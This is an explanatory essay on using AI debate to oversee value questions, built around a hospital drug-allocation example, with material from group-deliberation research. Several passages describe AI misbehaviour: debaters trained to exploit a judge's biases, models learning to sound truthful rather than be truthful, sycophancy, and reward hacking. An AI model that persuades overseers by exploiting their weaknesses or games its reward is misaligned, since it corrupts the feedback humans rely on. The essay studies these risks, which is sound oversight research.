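# Measuring deliberation quality when AI debate is used to oversee value questions

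## What is AI debate, and why would it be used on questions of value?

AI debate is a method for supervising AI systems. Two AI systems argue for opposing answers to a question, and a judge, who may be a person or a weaker AI model, reads the arguments and picks the winner. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed the method at OpenAI in *AI safety via debate* (2018). It is a form of scalable oversight, the term researchers use for ways of supervising an AI system whose work the supervisor cannot fully check unaided.

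Such techniques are needed because of how developers train language models. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people score or compare a model's outputs, a second model learns to predict their judgements, and developers train the first model to produce outputs that the second scores highly. This depends on people being able to tell good outputs from bad ones. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) points out that when people cannot tell true from false, RLHF trains models to sound truthful rather than to be truthful. Moral or political advice carries the same risk, since a rater who misses what is wrong with a recommendation will reward it for sounding wise.

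Irving and colleagues start from the observation that people can often recognise good work that they could not have produced. Someone who cannot do a backflip can still tell whether a robot has done one. But some answers are too hard for people to judge unaided. For example, a long treatment plan may look sound and contain one fatal error. The reader will probably see the error if somebody points it out, but that criticism may itself be misleading, and then somebody has to explain what is wrong with it. Continuing this exchange leads to a debate between two equally able AI systems, each of which gains by exposing the flaws in the other's case.

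### How a debate runs

Suppose a hospital has ten courses of a drug and forty patients who will probably die without it. It could give the drug to the ten patients most likely to survive with it, draw lots among all forty, or use another rule, such as treating the sickest or the youngest first. How it should choose is a value question, because the answer depends on what is good, right or fair, and not only on facts. Facts matter a great deal, such as how well doctors can predict who will survive. But two people who agree on every fact can still disagree about whether a patient with a 30% chance of survival has as strong a claim to the drug as a patient with a 60% chance.

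The debate begins when both debaters receive the question and state their answers. In the 2018 proposal, they choose their answers freely and may choose the same one. Experimenters usually assign opposing answers, so that one debater has to defend the wrong answer. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) also tests an intermediate version called open debate, in which one debater argues for the answer it prefers and the other has to oppose it.

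The debate then proceeds in rounds. Suppose Alice opens by arguing for treating the patients with the best chances, because the same ten courses will save more lives that way. Bob, arguing for the lottery, replies that the hospital's survival scores are lower for patients with chronic illness, which is more common among poorer patients, so the policy would indirectly favour the well-off. Alice answers that doctors can take chronic illness out of the score and that the ranking hardly changes. Bob must now rebut that reply, or his objection is weakened. Depending on the design, the debaters either write at the same time, seeing only earlier rounds, or take turns, which gives Bob the last word. The judge may only read the finished transcript or may take part. In the experiments by Michael and colleagues, the judge asked questions, stated after each round how probable each answer seemed, and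 decided when to end the debate.

Finally, the judge decides which debater wins, and the other loses. Irving and colleagues suggest instructing the judge to choose the debater "who said the most useful true thing".

The hospital debate above covered very little, leaving out the sickest patients, the families and what the hospital had promised anyone. Debates are narrow by design, because the full case for an answer is a tree of every point, every reply and every reply to a reply, which is far too large to show to a person. A debate follows one path through that tree. If both debaters are strong, each steers towards the other's weakest point, so an answer that holds up has probably withstood the strongest objections in the tree. Irving and colleagues compare this to the board game Go, where a novice who cannot assess a professional's moves can still tell which player was better by counting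 the score at the end.

"AI safety via debate" also gives the idea a mathematical form. The judge *H* is modelled as an algorithm that runs in polynomial time (roughly, one that stays fast as questions get longer). A judge answering a question *q* alone computes *H(q)* and can settle only questions in the class P. If a single system can supply an argument *x* for the judge to check, the judge can settle questions of the form ∃*x* *H(q, x)*, meaning "there is an argument that passes the check". These questions make up the class NP. If an opponent can reply, the form becomes ∃*x* ∀*y* *H(q, x, y)*, meaning that the first debater has an opening argument *x* that wins whatever reply *y* the opponent makes. With polynomially many alternating turns and perfect play by both debaters, the judge can settle every question in PSPACE, a class that includes perfect play in a game of Go with a limit on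 turns. In theory, then, a judge can supervise debaters far more capable than itself.

Irving and colleagues call this only an analogy, and they note that it models the judge as limited but free of error. That assumption matters a lot for value questions. A debate about a long calculation can end at a single sum that anyone can check, but the hospital debate may end at whether a 30% chance gives a patient as strong a claim as a 60% chance, which the judge can check only against their own sense of fairness.

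### From verdict to training

Debate can help someone make a single decision, but its inventors wanted it mainly as a source of training data. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) shows how a verdict becomes a reward. In its version of debate, one model plays both Alice, who proposes a solution to a mathematics problem, and Bob, who criticises it. A weaker judge model then votes eight times on whether Alice is right. If six votes go to Alice, she receives a reward of 0.75 and Bob receives 0.25. Training adjusts the model towards whatever earned more reward in each role.

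Human judges are slow and expensive, so the 2018 proposal has people judge some debates and a model trained on their verdicts judge the rest. It also allows developers to skip the debate after training and use the system's opening answer. The judge's standards, good or bad, therefore also shape answers that no judge reads.

Researchers compare debate with two simpler arrangements. One is consultancy, in which a single AI argues for one answer and the judge may question it. Michael and colleagues, who devised it, assigned their consultants the wrong answer half the time to imitate the worst case of RLHF, where one unreliable expert faces a person who cannot check its claims. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) observes that a person deciding whether to accept a single chatbot's answer is in the position of a consultancy judge. A consultant arguing for the hospital lottery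 could leave out how many more patients would die under it, and nobody would correct the omission unless the judge thought to ask.

The other comparison is with a judge who answers without hearing any arguments. It is easy to overlook but probably more informative than the comparison with consultancy. Debate can beat consultancy merely because a consultant arguing for the wrong answer misleads the judge, and Kenton and colleagues concede that this likely makes consultancy a weak baseline. Only the comparison with a judge working alone shows whether hearing the arguments was better than hearing nothing.

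### Why use debate for human values?

The 2018 paper presents debate as a way for AI systems to learn "complex human goals and preferences", and Irving and Askell (2019), in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, work out what that would involve. They define human values, roughly, as whatever leads people to choose one option over another, after correction by reflection and allowing for differences between groups. People cannot write these values down as rules, so the obvious alternative is to ask many people many questions about which of two outcomes is better and train a model on their answers.

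Irving and Askell expect the replies to be unreliable for several reasons. In the hospital example, someone who answers quickly may favour patients of their own age or background without noticing. Most people do not know what the drug does for a patient with failing kidneys, and even a well-informed and fair-minded person cannot hold forty medical histories in mind at once. Their last reason is that the correct answer may depend on the community. They cite the trust game, an experiment in which one player hands money to another and hopes to get some back. The proper amount to return may differ between communities, and a researcher can get it wrong by asking what most people do when it depends on what people think one should do.

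Debate is meant to replace a person's quick reply with the answer they would give if someone had pointed out their biases and they had all the relevant knowledge and as long as they liked to think. Philosophers call the end point of such a process reflective equilibrium, the state in which a person's principles and particular judgements fit together after full reflection. Nobody can think for as long as that would take. In the Future of Life Institute interview *AI Alignment through Debate with Geoffrey Irving* (2019), Irving describes debate as a way to compress the process into something a developer can run, in which the debaters search through the possible arguments and the person sees the ones that matter most. Asked what "useful" means for a question like "What should we do?", he says that the useful answer is the right action, so a good debate would have to go into why actions are good,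 including ethics and metaethics.

Irving and Askell qualify this large ambition. They doubt that reflective equilibrium is well defined for actual people, whose moral judgements come from a messy mix of reasoning, habit and emotion. They expect some disagreements to remain however much people reflect. They also focus mainly on the values of a single person, because that problem is hard enough. This leaves a serious gap for the hospital, whose policy binds patients, families and staff who may reflect for years and still disagree. It is not clear whose equilibrium the debate should approximate.

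### What the judge has to be good at

The case for debate rests on the hypothesis that when both debaters argue as convincingly as possible, the answers that win are true and useful. This hypothesis relies on the 2018 paper's claim that in a debate "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". A liar has to keep a false story consistent under attack, while the opponent only has to find one inconsistency.

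The claim is most plausible for plain facts. If Alice invents a survival rate, Bob can point to the real one. But neither "draw lots" nor "save the most lives" is a lie, and a debater can mislead a judge about the hospital without saying anything false, by dwelling on a single touching patient or by describing the lottery in words that make it sound careless. For value questions, the claim would have to be something like "it is harder to distort what matters than to show a judge the distortion". That may be true, but the fact that liars struggle to keep their stories straight is not evidence for it.

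Irving and colleagues recognize that debate could be hampered by belief bias, the tendency to rate an argument by whether one already accepts its conclusion. They ask whether any reply could change a judge's mind after the dishonest debater opens with a falsehood the judge already believes. They note that someone could expect debate to work for telling pictures of cats from pictures of dogs and still doubt that it would lead people away from mistaken moral sentiments. The experiments they call for include tests with human judges who are biased about a moral question.

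Irving and Askell build on this worry to conjecture that debate amplifies a judge's strengths and weaknesses. Suppose the judge in the hospital case feels, without quite admitting it, that smokers deserve the drug less. If the judge is willing to give up a prejudice once someone exposes it, Bob can win by exposing it, and the verdict will be fairer than the judge's unaided opinion. If the judge is happy to have the prejudice confirmed, a debater can win by mentioning smoking early and often, and the verdict will be worse. Debate would therefore help judges above some threshold of ability and harm those below it. Irving and Askell call this threshold an intuition, and they do not know which side of it ordinary people are on. The region in the middle could be very wide, and the threshold could vary so much between questions that even a strong judge falls short on many of them.

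Training increases the risk that debaters will exploit a judge's weaknesses, because it rewards whatever persuades. Thousands of practice debates can expose a weakness that a human speaker might never notice.

### The measurement problem

To find out which side of the threshold a judge is on, an experimenter needs to know when the judge is wrong. But debate is for questions with no other source of truth, since developers would train directly on such a source if it existed, so nobody can check whether the debate reached the correct answer. Irving and Askell identify this problem but do not solve it.

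Their way round it is to begin with questions for which the experimenters hold an answer key, meaning an independently known correct answer, and the judge does not. Most experiments since have done this, and the dependence runs deep. Michael and colleagues, who used reading-comprehension questions about short stories, scored each judge by the formula

*S* = log₂(*p*\*) − 0.05*t*,

where *p*\* is the probability that the judge finally gives to the correct answer and *t* is the number of times the judge chose to continue. A judge who continues twice and ends 80% sure of the right answer scores about −0.42; perfect confidence in the right answer with no extra rounds scores 0. The formula rewards honest and economical judging. For the hospital question nobody can compute it, because nobody can say which answer *p*\* refers to.

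An overseer of the hospital debate might see that the judge began 40% in favour of the lottery and ended at 70%. The overseer couldn't tell from those numbers whether the judge had learned that the survival scores were unfair or had been swayed by a good speech.

Irving offers two partial remedies in the Future of Life Institute interview. The first is to use a question where some aspect of the answer is beyond serious dispute. His example is two job applications that are identical except for a name that suggests the applicant is black or white. Whatever the right decision is, the name should not change it. The hospital could run the same test with two files that differ only in the patient's name. If a debater wins by exploiting the name, that exposes a failure, but a judge who passes the test may still be wrong about the lottery. The second remedy is to find two experts who agree, then flip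 a coin to decide which of them must argue for the opposite view. Expert consensus then serves as the answer key, so this works only where experts agree, and they often disagree on value questions.

In their 2026 training study, Kenton and colleagues list value judgements among the tasks where such oversight is most needed. They tested debate on mathematics, however, and call its transfer to areas without verifiable answers the most critical open question. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*, did run debates on moral and other subjective questions. They accept that they cannot compute a judge's accuracy on these questions, but argue that the work matters because poor training signals there could amplify bias and sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear).

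### A field with the same problem

Irving and Askell name political science among the disciplines that could help. Political scientists who study deliberative democracy, the idea that public decisions should come from an exchange of reasons as well as a count of votes, have always worked without an answer key. Much of their evidence comes from mini-publics, which are groups of citizens, usually chosen by lot, who deliberate on an issue with a facilitator. Members typically hear from experts and advocates, discuss the issue in small groups over several days or weekends, and then vote or write recommendations. Ireland's Citizens' Assembly, which first met in 2016 and had 99 members of the public and a chair, recommended that the country loosen its constitutional restrictions on abortion. Voters removed the ban in 2018. The vote shows that the public agreed with the assembly, but the public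 can be wrong. If a mini-public took up the hospital's question, its organisers would lack an answer key, as the overseer of an AI debate does.

Researchers in this field therefore looked for other signs of quality. They examined how speakers justified their claims and treated their opponents, and whether people's choices came to fit the reasons they gave. Members of the mini-publics they studied talk to each other, may change their minds as they go, and reach their own conclusions, whereas the judge in an AI debate reads a contest between two parties who gain only by winning.

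## How do value questions differ from factual ones, and what could make an answer better?

The hospital's question about its ten courses of the drug is really several questions, and argument can settle some of them.

Some of the questions Alice and Bob disagree about are factual. Suppose there is only enough of a drug to treat ten of forty patients, and nobody survives without it. With the drug, the ten patients with the best prospects would each have a 60% chance of surviving, and the average across all forty is 35%. Treating those ten would save six people on average, while drawing lots would save three and a half. If Bob doubts the 60%, Alice can point to the records of earlier patients. The records may be thin, and the two may interpret them differently, but both know what sort of evidence would prove one of them wrong.

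Others are conceptual, meaning that they depend on how words are defined. Bob says that a lottery treats all the patients equally. It does give each of them the same one-in-four chance of getting the drug, but not the same chance of living. A patient with a 60% chance of living on the drug has a 15% chance overall, while a patient with a 30% chance on the drug has 7.5%. To equalise their chances of living, the hospital would have to make the second patient twice as likely to win the draw. Arguing can clear up this kind of confusion by distinguishing the two meanings of "equal", and anyone who follows the arithmetic will see the difference.

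The remaining question is whether saving two or three more lives justifies giving thirty people no chance. No record or definition can settle this, but the debaters can still argue about it. Bob could ask whether Alice would turn away a patient with a 59% chance in favour of one with 60%. Alice could ask whether Bob would keep his lottery if it saved one person and the ranking saved nine. Questions like these help the judge see what accepting a principle would commit them to. A judge who dislikes that commitment can either reject the principle or accept the consequence, and both choices are logically consistent.

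Irving and Askell argue in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* that values are entangled with so many facts that nobody can cleanly separate the two when building a model. For example, a system has to recognise gender to apply a rule that mentions it, and several commercial classifiers that erred on 1% of white men failed on up to 34% of black women. Such factual mistakes would make a fair rule unfair. Similarly, when Alice calls the lottery "careless with lives", she is making one claim about how many people will die and another about how much that should count. A judge who accepts the first may accept the second without noticing.

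### When one person with the right answer can carry a group

The psychologist Patrick Laughlin drew a related distinction in 1980 between two kinds of group task. An intellective task, such as an algebra problem, has an answer that someone can demonstrate to be correct. A judgmental task, such as a jury's decision, does not, and the group succeeds simply by agreeing. Levine and Smith (2013), in *Group Cognition*, set out the four conditions that Laughlin and his colleague Ellis later gave for an answer to be demonstrable:

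1. The group agrees on a verbal or mathematical system for finding the answer.
2. It has enough information to derive the answer within that system.
3. At least one member knows the answer and is able and willing to demonstrate it.
4. The other members can recognise a correct answer when they see one.

Few tasks meet all four conditions, so psychologists usually treat demonstrability as a matter of degree. It depends on the people as well as the task, because a proof can't demonstrate an answer to someone who cannot follow it.

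These conditions fit AI debate well. The debaters are supposed to supply the third, and the method relies on the fourth, that a judge can recognise an answer they could not have found. But the value part of the hospital question does not meet even the first condition. Alice counts lives and Bob counts chances, and no agreed system would show that either has made a mistake, however clever the debaters or attentive the judge.

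Laughlin's experiments show how much demonstrability matters. In *Social decision schemes of the same four-person groups* (1976), Laughlin, Kerr and colleagues gave 501 high-school students the Remote Associates Test, in which the solver looks for a word that links three others, and the Otis test of general mental ability. The students took the tests alone, then again either in cooperative groups of four or, as a control, alone. The researchers then compared ten models of how individual answers might combine into a group answer.

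On the word-association test, the "truth wins" model fit best, meaning that if one member had the answer, the group adopted it. This makes sense because a linking word is hard to find but easy to check. On the Otis test, the correct answer prevailed when three or four members knew it, but a single member who knew it came under strong pressure to conform. The same groups took both tests, so the difference cannot come from one test having more open-minded participants.

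Levine and Smith describe a similar pattern across later research. One correct member is enough for a group to reach the right answer when the solution is obvious once someone states it, as in algebra. Groups need two correct members for vocabulary, general knowledge and analogies, where a correct answer is harder to recognise. This is called "truth-supported wins".

Groups can do more than copy their best member. *Groups perform better than the best individuals on letters-to-numbers problems* describes a 2006 experiment by Laughlin's team at the University of Illinois, in which students had to work out which digit each letter stood for. They proposed equations in letters, received the answers in letters, and tested their guesses. Groups of three, four or five needed fewer trials than the best of an equal number of people working alone. Scientific American's *Better Than Individuals* reported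 that 760 students took part and that pairs did no better than two people working alone. The correct answers to these problems are about as easy to demonstrate as any, so the result is encouraging for debates about calculations but gives little reason for optimism about the lottery.

On judgmental tasks, the larger faction usually prevails. Levine and Smith give four possible reasons. A larger faction has more arguments and more speaking time. It can also reward and punish the others socially. People in a minority begin to doubt their own opinion. And members who want the group to finish move towards the position closest to winning. Only the first reason involves arguments, and even there the faction benefits from having many arguments whether or not they are good.

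Most of this evidence comes from research on juries, which are an imperfect model of groups discussing value questions. Jurors often cannot demonstrate whether the defendant did it, but there is a fact to get right. A group discussing the lottery may have no such fact, so it would be a guess to say that majorities have exactly as much influence there.

Massolo and Traversi (2025), in *Comparing Individual and Collective Performance in Deductive Reasoning across Content Types*, come closer to value questions. They asked Argentine psychology students whether the conclusions of short arguments followed from their premises. In one study, 115 students judged arguments about ordinary facts, and in the other, 111 judged arguments for and against abortion. Each student answered alone, then in a small group, then alone again. Both tasks have correct answers, because an argument's validity doesn't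 depend on whether anyone likes its conclusion. Discussion raised accuracy from 71% to 78% on the factual arguments and from 67% to 77% on the abortion arguments.

Massolo and Traversi conclude that "truth wins" best described the groups discussing facts and that majority rule best described those discussing abortion. They offer an explanation they call highly speculative, that students in the second study were trying to persuade each other about abortion when they should have been checking the logic. The figures support the conclusion only weakly. The percentages for the first study are based on all group answers, while those for the second are based only on correct ones. When exactly one member had started with the right answer, the group reached it 27% of the time on factual arguments and in 7 of 17 cases (41%) on abortion, the opposite of what we would expect if the conclusion were right.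 Also, 92% of the students in the abortion study favoured abortion rights, so most groups had no disagreement about the value at stake. The study does show that discussion can improve reasoning about a heated subject when there is a correct answer to find, but not whether value content makes people defer to the majority.

### Is there a truth to find, or only a fair way to decide?

One answer to a value question may be better than another even if nobody can demonstrate it. The political theorist Hélène Landemore calls the view that at least some political questions have better and worse answers "political cognitivism". *Assessing the epistemic quality of democratic decision-making* (Friberg-Fernros and Karlsson Schaffer, 2017) divides this view into two forms. The strong form holds that good procedures help people reach decisions that are good by some independent standard, such as respect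 for basic rights or the greatest total welfare. The weak form holds that good procedures help people avoid bad decisions, which doesn't require anyone to say what the best decision would be.

Landemore defends the strong form in *Democratic Reason* (2013), arguing that when many different people deliberate, they bring more perspectives to a problem and so tend to solve it better. One of her examples is the film *Twelve Angry Men*, in which a lone juror persuades eleven others that the case against the defendant is weak. The film illustrates "truth wins", but the jury research suggests that real juries more often go the way the majority was leaning at the start.

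Another argument for the strong form comes from the Marquis de Condorcet, who in 1785 proved what is now called the jury theorem. Feld and Grofman (1984), in *The accuracy of group majority decisions in groups with added members*, state it for a choice between two options, one of which is the "correct" or "better" one. Suppose each of *n* voters, with *n* odd, independently has the same probability *p* of choosing it. The probability that the majority chooses it is

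*P* = Σ C(*n*, *k*) *p*ᵏ(1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, summed over every *k* greater than *n*/2,

where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to pick *k* voters out of *n*. If *p* is 0.6, three voters are right about 65% of the time, eleven about 75%, and a hundred and one about 98%. If *p* is 0.4, the same hundred and one voters are right only 2% of the time. Irving and Askell mention this when they consider using teams of judges, since majority voting could strengthen weakly good judgement or make weakly bad judgement worse.

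The theorem gives limited help to someone overseeing a debate about the lottery. It assumes that one option is better and gives no way to find out whether *p* is above one half. It also requires the voters' errors to be independent. A hundred judges who read the same moving speech about the same patient may all make the same mistake, in which case their agreement is little better evidence than one judge's opinion.

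The most serious objection to measuring decisions against an independent truth is that people disagree about what the truth is, so the overseer has no agreed answers to check against. Judging decisions by their consequences doesn't easily solve this, because someone has to decide when to count them. A policy that saves the most patients this month may make poorer families distrust the hospital for years. Irving and Askell avoid the issue by setting aside what is objectively good, which they say isn't yet available as a target for training AI, whether or not it exists.

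In *Democratic Authority* (2008), the philosopher David Estlund replies by looking for the worst outcomes. He lists "primary bads", such as war, famine and genocide, that people with very different values agree a government should avoid. A procedure that tends to avoid them is better than one that doesn't, and people can agree on this without agreeing on what justice requires. But as Friberg-Fernros and Karlsson Schaffer point out, most decisions are too ordinary for the list to apply. Neither the lottery nor the ranking would cause any of these bads, so the hospital would need a shorter and more local list. It might include letting courses of the drug expire unused, or selling them to the highest bidder.

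Someone who gives up on finding the truth may rely on fair procedure instead. On this view, a decision is good if people made it in the right way, and there is no further question about whether they got it right. John Rawls used gambling to illustrate what he called pure procedural justice. If the bets were fair and nobody cheated, the winnings are fair, whoever wins. Procedure is also easy to observe, since an overseer can check whether Alice and Bob had the same number of words, whether they took turns having the last word, and whether the judge questioned both.

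Estlund objects that tossing a coin is also fair. If fairness were all that mattered, the hospital could skip the debate and toss a coin to choose between the lottery and the ranking. A defender of pure procedure can answer that a coin ignores what people have to say, and that treating people as equals includes listening to their reasons. That seems right, but it concedes much of Estlund's point, because one reason to listen is that decisions that respond to people's reasons tend to be better. Estlund himself holds that a democratic decision has authority because it comes from a procedure that everyone can accept and that does better than chance, and that it keeps this authority even when it is wrong.

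In AI debate, fairness between the debaters matters only as a means. Equal word limits are useful because an unequal contest could hide the better argument. The hospital owes fairness to the forty patients, who take no part in the debate. A debate could be perfectly balanced between Alice and Bob and never mention the families.

### Would the answer survive more thought?

Reflective equilibrium, which Irving and Askell want debate to approximate, comes from Rawls's *A Theory of Justice* (1971). A person starts with considered judgements, which are those they make calmly, confidently and without a personal stake in the matter, such as Rawls's example that racial discrimination is unjust. They then look for principles that would explain these judgements. Some principles will conflict with the judgements, and the person must revise one or the other, going back and forth until the two fit.

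A judge in the hospital debate might start with the principle that the hospital should save as many lives as possible and the conviction that it must not turn people away for being disabled. Bob points out that some disabilities lower a patient's chance of surviving with the drug. The judge now has to limit the principle, give up the conviction or find a third position, perhaps that the hospital should draw lots among patients whose chances are similar. If that position also explains the judge's other convictions, the judge has moved closer to equilibrium.

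Nobody can observe the end of this process, but an overseer can check whether a verdict is stable. New debaters could argue the question again, the same debaters could swap sides, and the judge could reconsider it a week later. If the verdict flips each time, the judge was probably just reacting to the last good speech.

A person's view can be stable simply because they are stubborn. The philosopher Richard Brandt raised a deeper version of this objection to Rawls, arguing that if someone's starting judgements are prejudices, making them consistent only produces consistent prejudices. Norman Daniels replied by defending a "wide" reflective equilibrium, in which a person's view must also hold up against rival moral theories and what is known about people and societies. A slaveholder's opinions might be consistent and still fail this test, because they depend on false beliefs about the people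 enslaved. The overseer should therefore count stability in a view's favour only once the judge has faced the strongest opposing case and can explain why it failed. Even then, two careful judges may settle on different views.

Irving and Askell also cite the economist Robert Sugden, who denies that each person contains a perfectly rational self, cut off from the world by an error-prone psychology. If he is right, removing a judge's biases may not uncover an existing answer. The order in which the judge hears the arguments could partly create the answer. An overseer can test for this by giving similar judges the same arguments in different orders. If the judges reach different stable positions, there is little reason to treat either position as what they "really" thought.

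When people still disagree after reflection, Irving and Askell suggest that an AI system should choose an action that is reasonable on either view, or wait while people deliberate further. They admit that waiting is not always possible, as when a car's brakes fail and the driver has to swerve one way or the other. The hospital faces the same problem, because the patients will die if it keeps deliberating until everyone's view is stable.

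### Agreement, and agreement about what is in dispute

One might expect good arguments to lead people to agree. Jürgen Habermas, whose work inspired much of deliberative democracy, held that under ideal conditions only the "forceless force of the better argument" would move people, and many early deliberative democrats took reasoned consensus as the goal. Agreement is also appealing because it is easy to count.

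But conformity also produces agreement. The one student who knew the right answer on the Otis test came under pressure to join a consensus on the wrong one. A Habermasian can fairly reply that such a consensus doesn't count, because it did not come from free argument. But that makes consensus useless as a measure by itself, since the overseer also has to find out how the agreement came about. On the lottery, a discussion that left everyone agreeing might well be more worrying than one that left two groups with clear reasons for disagreeing.

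John Dryzek and Simon Niemeyer proposed a less demanding ideal in *Reconciling Pluralism and Consensus as Political Ideals* (2006). They argued that people who disagree about what to do can still reach meta-consensus, an agreement about the disagreement itself, which takes three forms. In normative meta-consensus, people accept that the other side's values are legitimate. Alice grants that equal chances matter, even though she ranks them below lives saved. In epistemic meta-consensus, people accept that disputed factual beliefs are credible. Bob thinks the survival scores are unreliable, and Alice, who trusts them, agrees that a sensible person could doubt them. In preference meta-consensus, people agree on which options to consider and how those options relate to each other. Alice and Bob might both see a lottery restricted to patients above some minimum chance of survival as a compromise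 between their first choices.

*How Deliberation Happens* (Niemeyer, Veri and colleagues, 2023) adds a requirement that makes the idea testable. If people share an understanding of the issue, their differences over what to do should be in proportion to their differences over the considerations, meaning the values, beliefs and facts that bear on the decision. For example, some people see drug addiction mainly as a matter of personality and individual health, and favour decriminalisation and social support. Others see it mainly as a result of the profits dealers make, and favour changing the incentives of sellers and users. In a group that reasons well, the more members agree with one of these views, the more they will support the policies that go with it. If two members see addiction in almost the same way but want opposite policies, that is a sign that something has gone wrong. Researchers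 can measure how well a whole group fits this pattern by surveying its members before and after they deliberate.

People are supposed to reach this fit by checking each other's coherence. Niemeyer and colleagues imagine a group in which a trusted environmentalist speaks up for nuclear power. The others are puzzled because they had assumed that environmentalists oppose it. She explains that she now thinks the risks of climate change are greater than those of nuclear power. The group then has to decide whether to believe her about the risks, trust her less or change its idea of what an environmentalist should think. The discussion can improve everyone's understanding even if nobody adopts her conclusion.

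Niemeyer and colleagues prefer this standard to measuring changes of opinion, which other researchers sometimes treat as a sign of good deliberation. Opinions can also change through group polarisation, in which like-minded people talk each other into more extreme versions of their views. A measure of opinion change would score the hospital judge's move from 40% to 70% the same whatever caused it.

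The strongest objection to meta-consensus is that a whole group can share a mistaken view of the issue. If every member of the hospital's ethics committee assumed that poor patients would not finish their treatment, their preferences could fit their beliefs perfectly. Niemeyer and colleagues answer that they require integration as well as coherence. Integration means that the group takes all the relevant considerations into account, and they expect this to weed out conspiracy theories and other views that are coherent only because they leave things out. But they also hold that the group itself should determine through deliberation what is relevant, and a committee with no poor members may never think of the consideration that would upset its view. Their answer therefore depends on who is in the group or, in an AI debate, on whether at least one debater raises what the judge would rather not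 hear.

Meta-consensus is also a relation between people, so a single judge cannot have it, however well they reason. To use it as a standard, an overseer would need a panel of judges with different starting views and would have to ask them about considerations as well as the verdict.

### Mistakes that people can recognise without agreeing on the answer

People on both sides of a value question can recognize some mistakes in a conclusion, most plainly factual ones. If the judge chose the ranking because Alice said that the drug never works in patients with failing kidneys, when in fact it can, the judge's conclusion is flawed, whatever one thinks of lotteries. According to Friberg-Fernros and Karlsson Schaffer, the political theorist James Bohman values deliberation between different perspectives because it reduces error, even if it cannot be relied on to find the truth.

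A conclusion can rest on true statements and still be worse than it should be because somebody left a fact out. Psychologists study this with "hidden profile" tasks, which Levine and Smith describe. For example, a group chooses between two job candidates. The facts as a whole favour candidate A, but every member knows the facts in favour of B, while each fact in favour of A is known to only one member. Groups tend to discuss what everyone already knows, and they often choose B. An experimenter can see that the group has failed without having a theory of what makes a good employee, because the group's own way of weighing facts would have led it to A if its members had shared everything they knew. This failure is less common when the experimenter presents the task as having a demonstrably correct answer. So telling people that a question is purely a matter of opinion may do some harm if they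 then stop looking for relevant facts.

Not every factual error affects the verdict, though. A judge may have a false belief about kidneys but hold the same verdict for several other reasons. To check, the overseer can correct the error and ask again. If the verdict changes, the error was supporting it. If it doesn't, either the disagreement has another source or the reasons the judge gave never influenced the verdict.

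Friberg-Fernros and Karlsson Schaffer propose a related standard, adequate support, which an argument meets when its stated reasons, if true, support its conclusion. They distinguish picking the right answer, which someone can do by tossing a coin, from tracking the truth, which means reaching the answer for good reasons. Only tracking is a reliable way to get the next answer right. "The scores are unreliable for three of the patients, so the hospital should draw lots among all forty" is inadequately supported as it stands, and a supporter of the lottery can see that as easily as an opponent. Because a valid argument can start from false premises, they claim only that adequate support is necessary for a reliably good decision. They also allow that a compromise nobody can fully justify may sometimes be worth more than a well-argued decision.

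Invariance tests check for another kind of mistake, a verdict that depends on something everyone agrees is irrelevant. Irving and Askell give the example of two job applications that differ only in the name. They take it from an experiment by Bertrand and Mullainathan, who sent around 5,000 résumés in reply to real job ads and randomly varied whether the name sounded white or African American. The name significantly changed an applicant's chance of a reply. Irving and Askell propose adding a few steps of debate. A debater who argued against a candidate because of the name, or because of something inferred from it, might look so obviously racist that the judge would turn against the argument. They call the agreement that names should not matter a partial source of truth.

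The employers in the original experiment did not know they were being studied, but a judge in a debate would know and might behave better than usual as a result. Discussion also may not remove bias. *Bias in Judgment* (Kerr, MacCoun and Kramer, 1996) reviewed research on whether groups are more or less prone than individuals to systematic errors of judgement, and found no clear or general pattern. Debate could shrink or enlarge the effect of a name, so an overseer has to run the test both with and without the debate.

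The main objection to invariance tests is that they require people to agree on what is irrelevant, and people tend to agree mainly about the easy cases. The hospital can safely swap patients' names in a test, but not their ages, because some people think a twenty-year-old has a stronger claim than an eighty-year-old and others think that favoring the younger patient is plain discrimination. A test based on either view would assume an answer to the question under debate. The best reply is to test only features that both debaters' supporters agree are irrelevant, and to accept that this leaves much of the question unexamined.

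### Finding a worse verdict without knowing the best one

An old experiment of Laughlin's shows how people can reject wrong answers before anyone knows the right one. An experimenter thinks of a rule for playing cards, such as "diamonds", and lays down a card that fits it, say the four of diamonds. The group guesses a rule, perhaps "fours", and plays the four of spades to test it. The experimenter says that the card doesn't fit, which refutes "fours". "Diamonds" and "red cards" both still fit the evidence, which favours neither. Levine and Smith note that everyone can see a refuted rule is wrong, but that groups often choose between the surviving rules by majority, as they do on judgmental tasks. *Collective Versus Individual Induction* (Laughlin, VanderStoep and Hollingshead, 1991) compared groups of four with four people working separately on such problems. The groups did about as well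 as the second-best individual at finding the correct rule, and as well as the best individual at rejecting rules that the evidence had excluded.

An overseer of value debates could work in a similar way. Suppose four judges read debates about the hospital. The first chooses the ranking, then changes her mind when someone corrects a mistake in the survival figures. The second chooses the lottery, but switches to the ranking when a patient's name changes. The third chooses the lottery and the fourth chooses the ranking. Both have their facts right and give reasons that support their conclusions, and neither changes their verdict when the names change or when new debaters make the best case for the other side. The overseer has reason to distrust the first two verdicts as they stand, but none to prefer the third to the fourth.

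This comparison is about how the judges reached their verdicts. The second judge's lottery may be the right policy, and the third judge, who also chose it, may have shown why. But the name test shows that the second judge's choice is no evidence for the lottery. Value questions also differ from the card game, where a true rule exists and enough cards will eventually eliminate its rivals. On a value question, there is no guarantee that more tests would leave only one answer.

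The same reasoning applies to one judge before and after a debate. If she fails the name test beforehand, passes it afterwards and does at least as well on everything else, the debate improved her judgement in that respect, even if her verdict is still "lottery". If her verdict changed but her results on every test stayed the same, the overseer has no evidence of improvement, however confident she has become. Mixed results are harder to assess. Suppose the debate stopped her favouring certain names but left her believing something false about kidney failure. The overseer could correct the false belief and ask her again. If that is impossible, the overseer has to decide which fault is worse, which depends on how much harm each would do to the patients and how much the unfairness of favouring certain names should count.

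## How do researchers score the quality of what is said?

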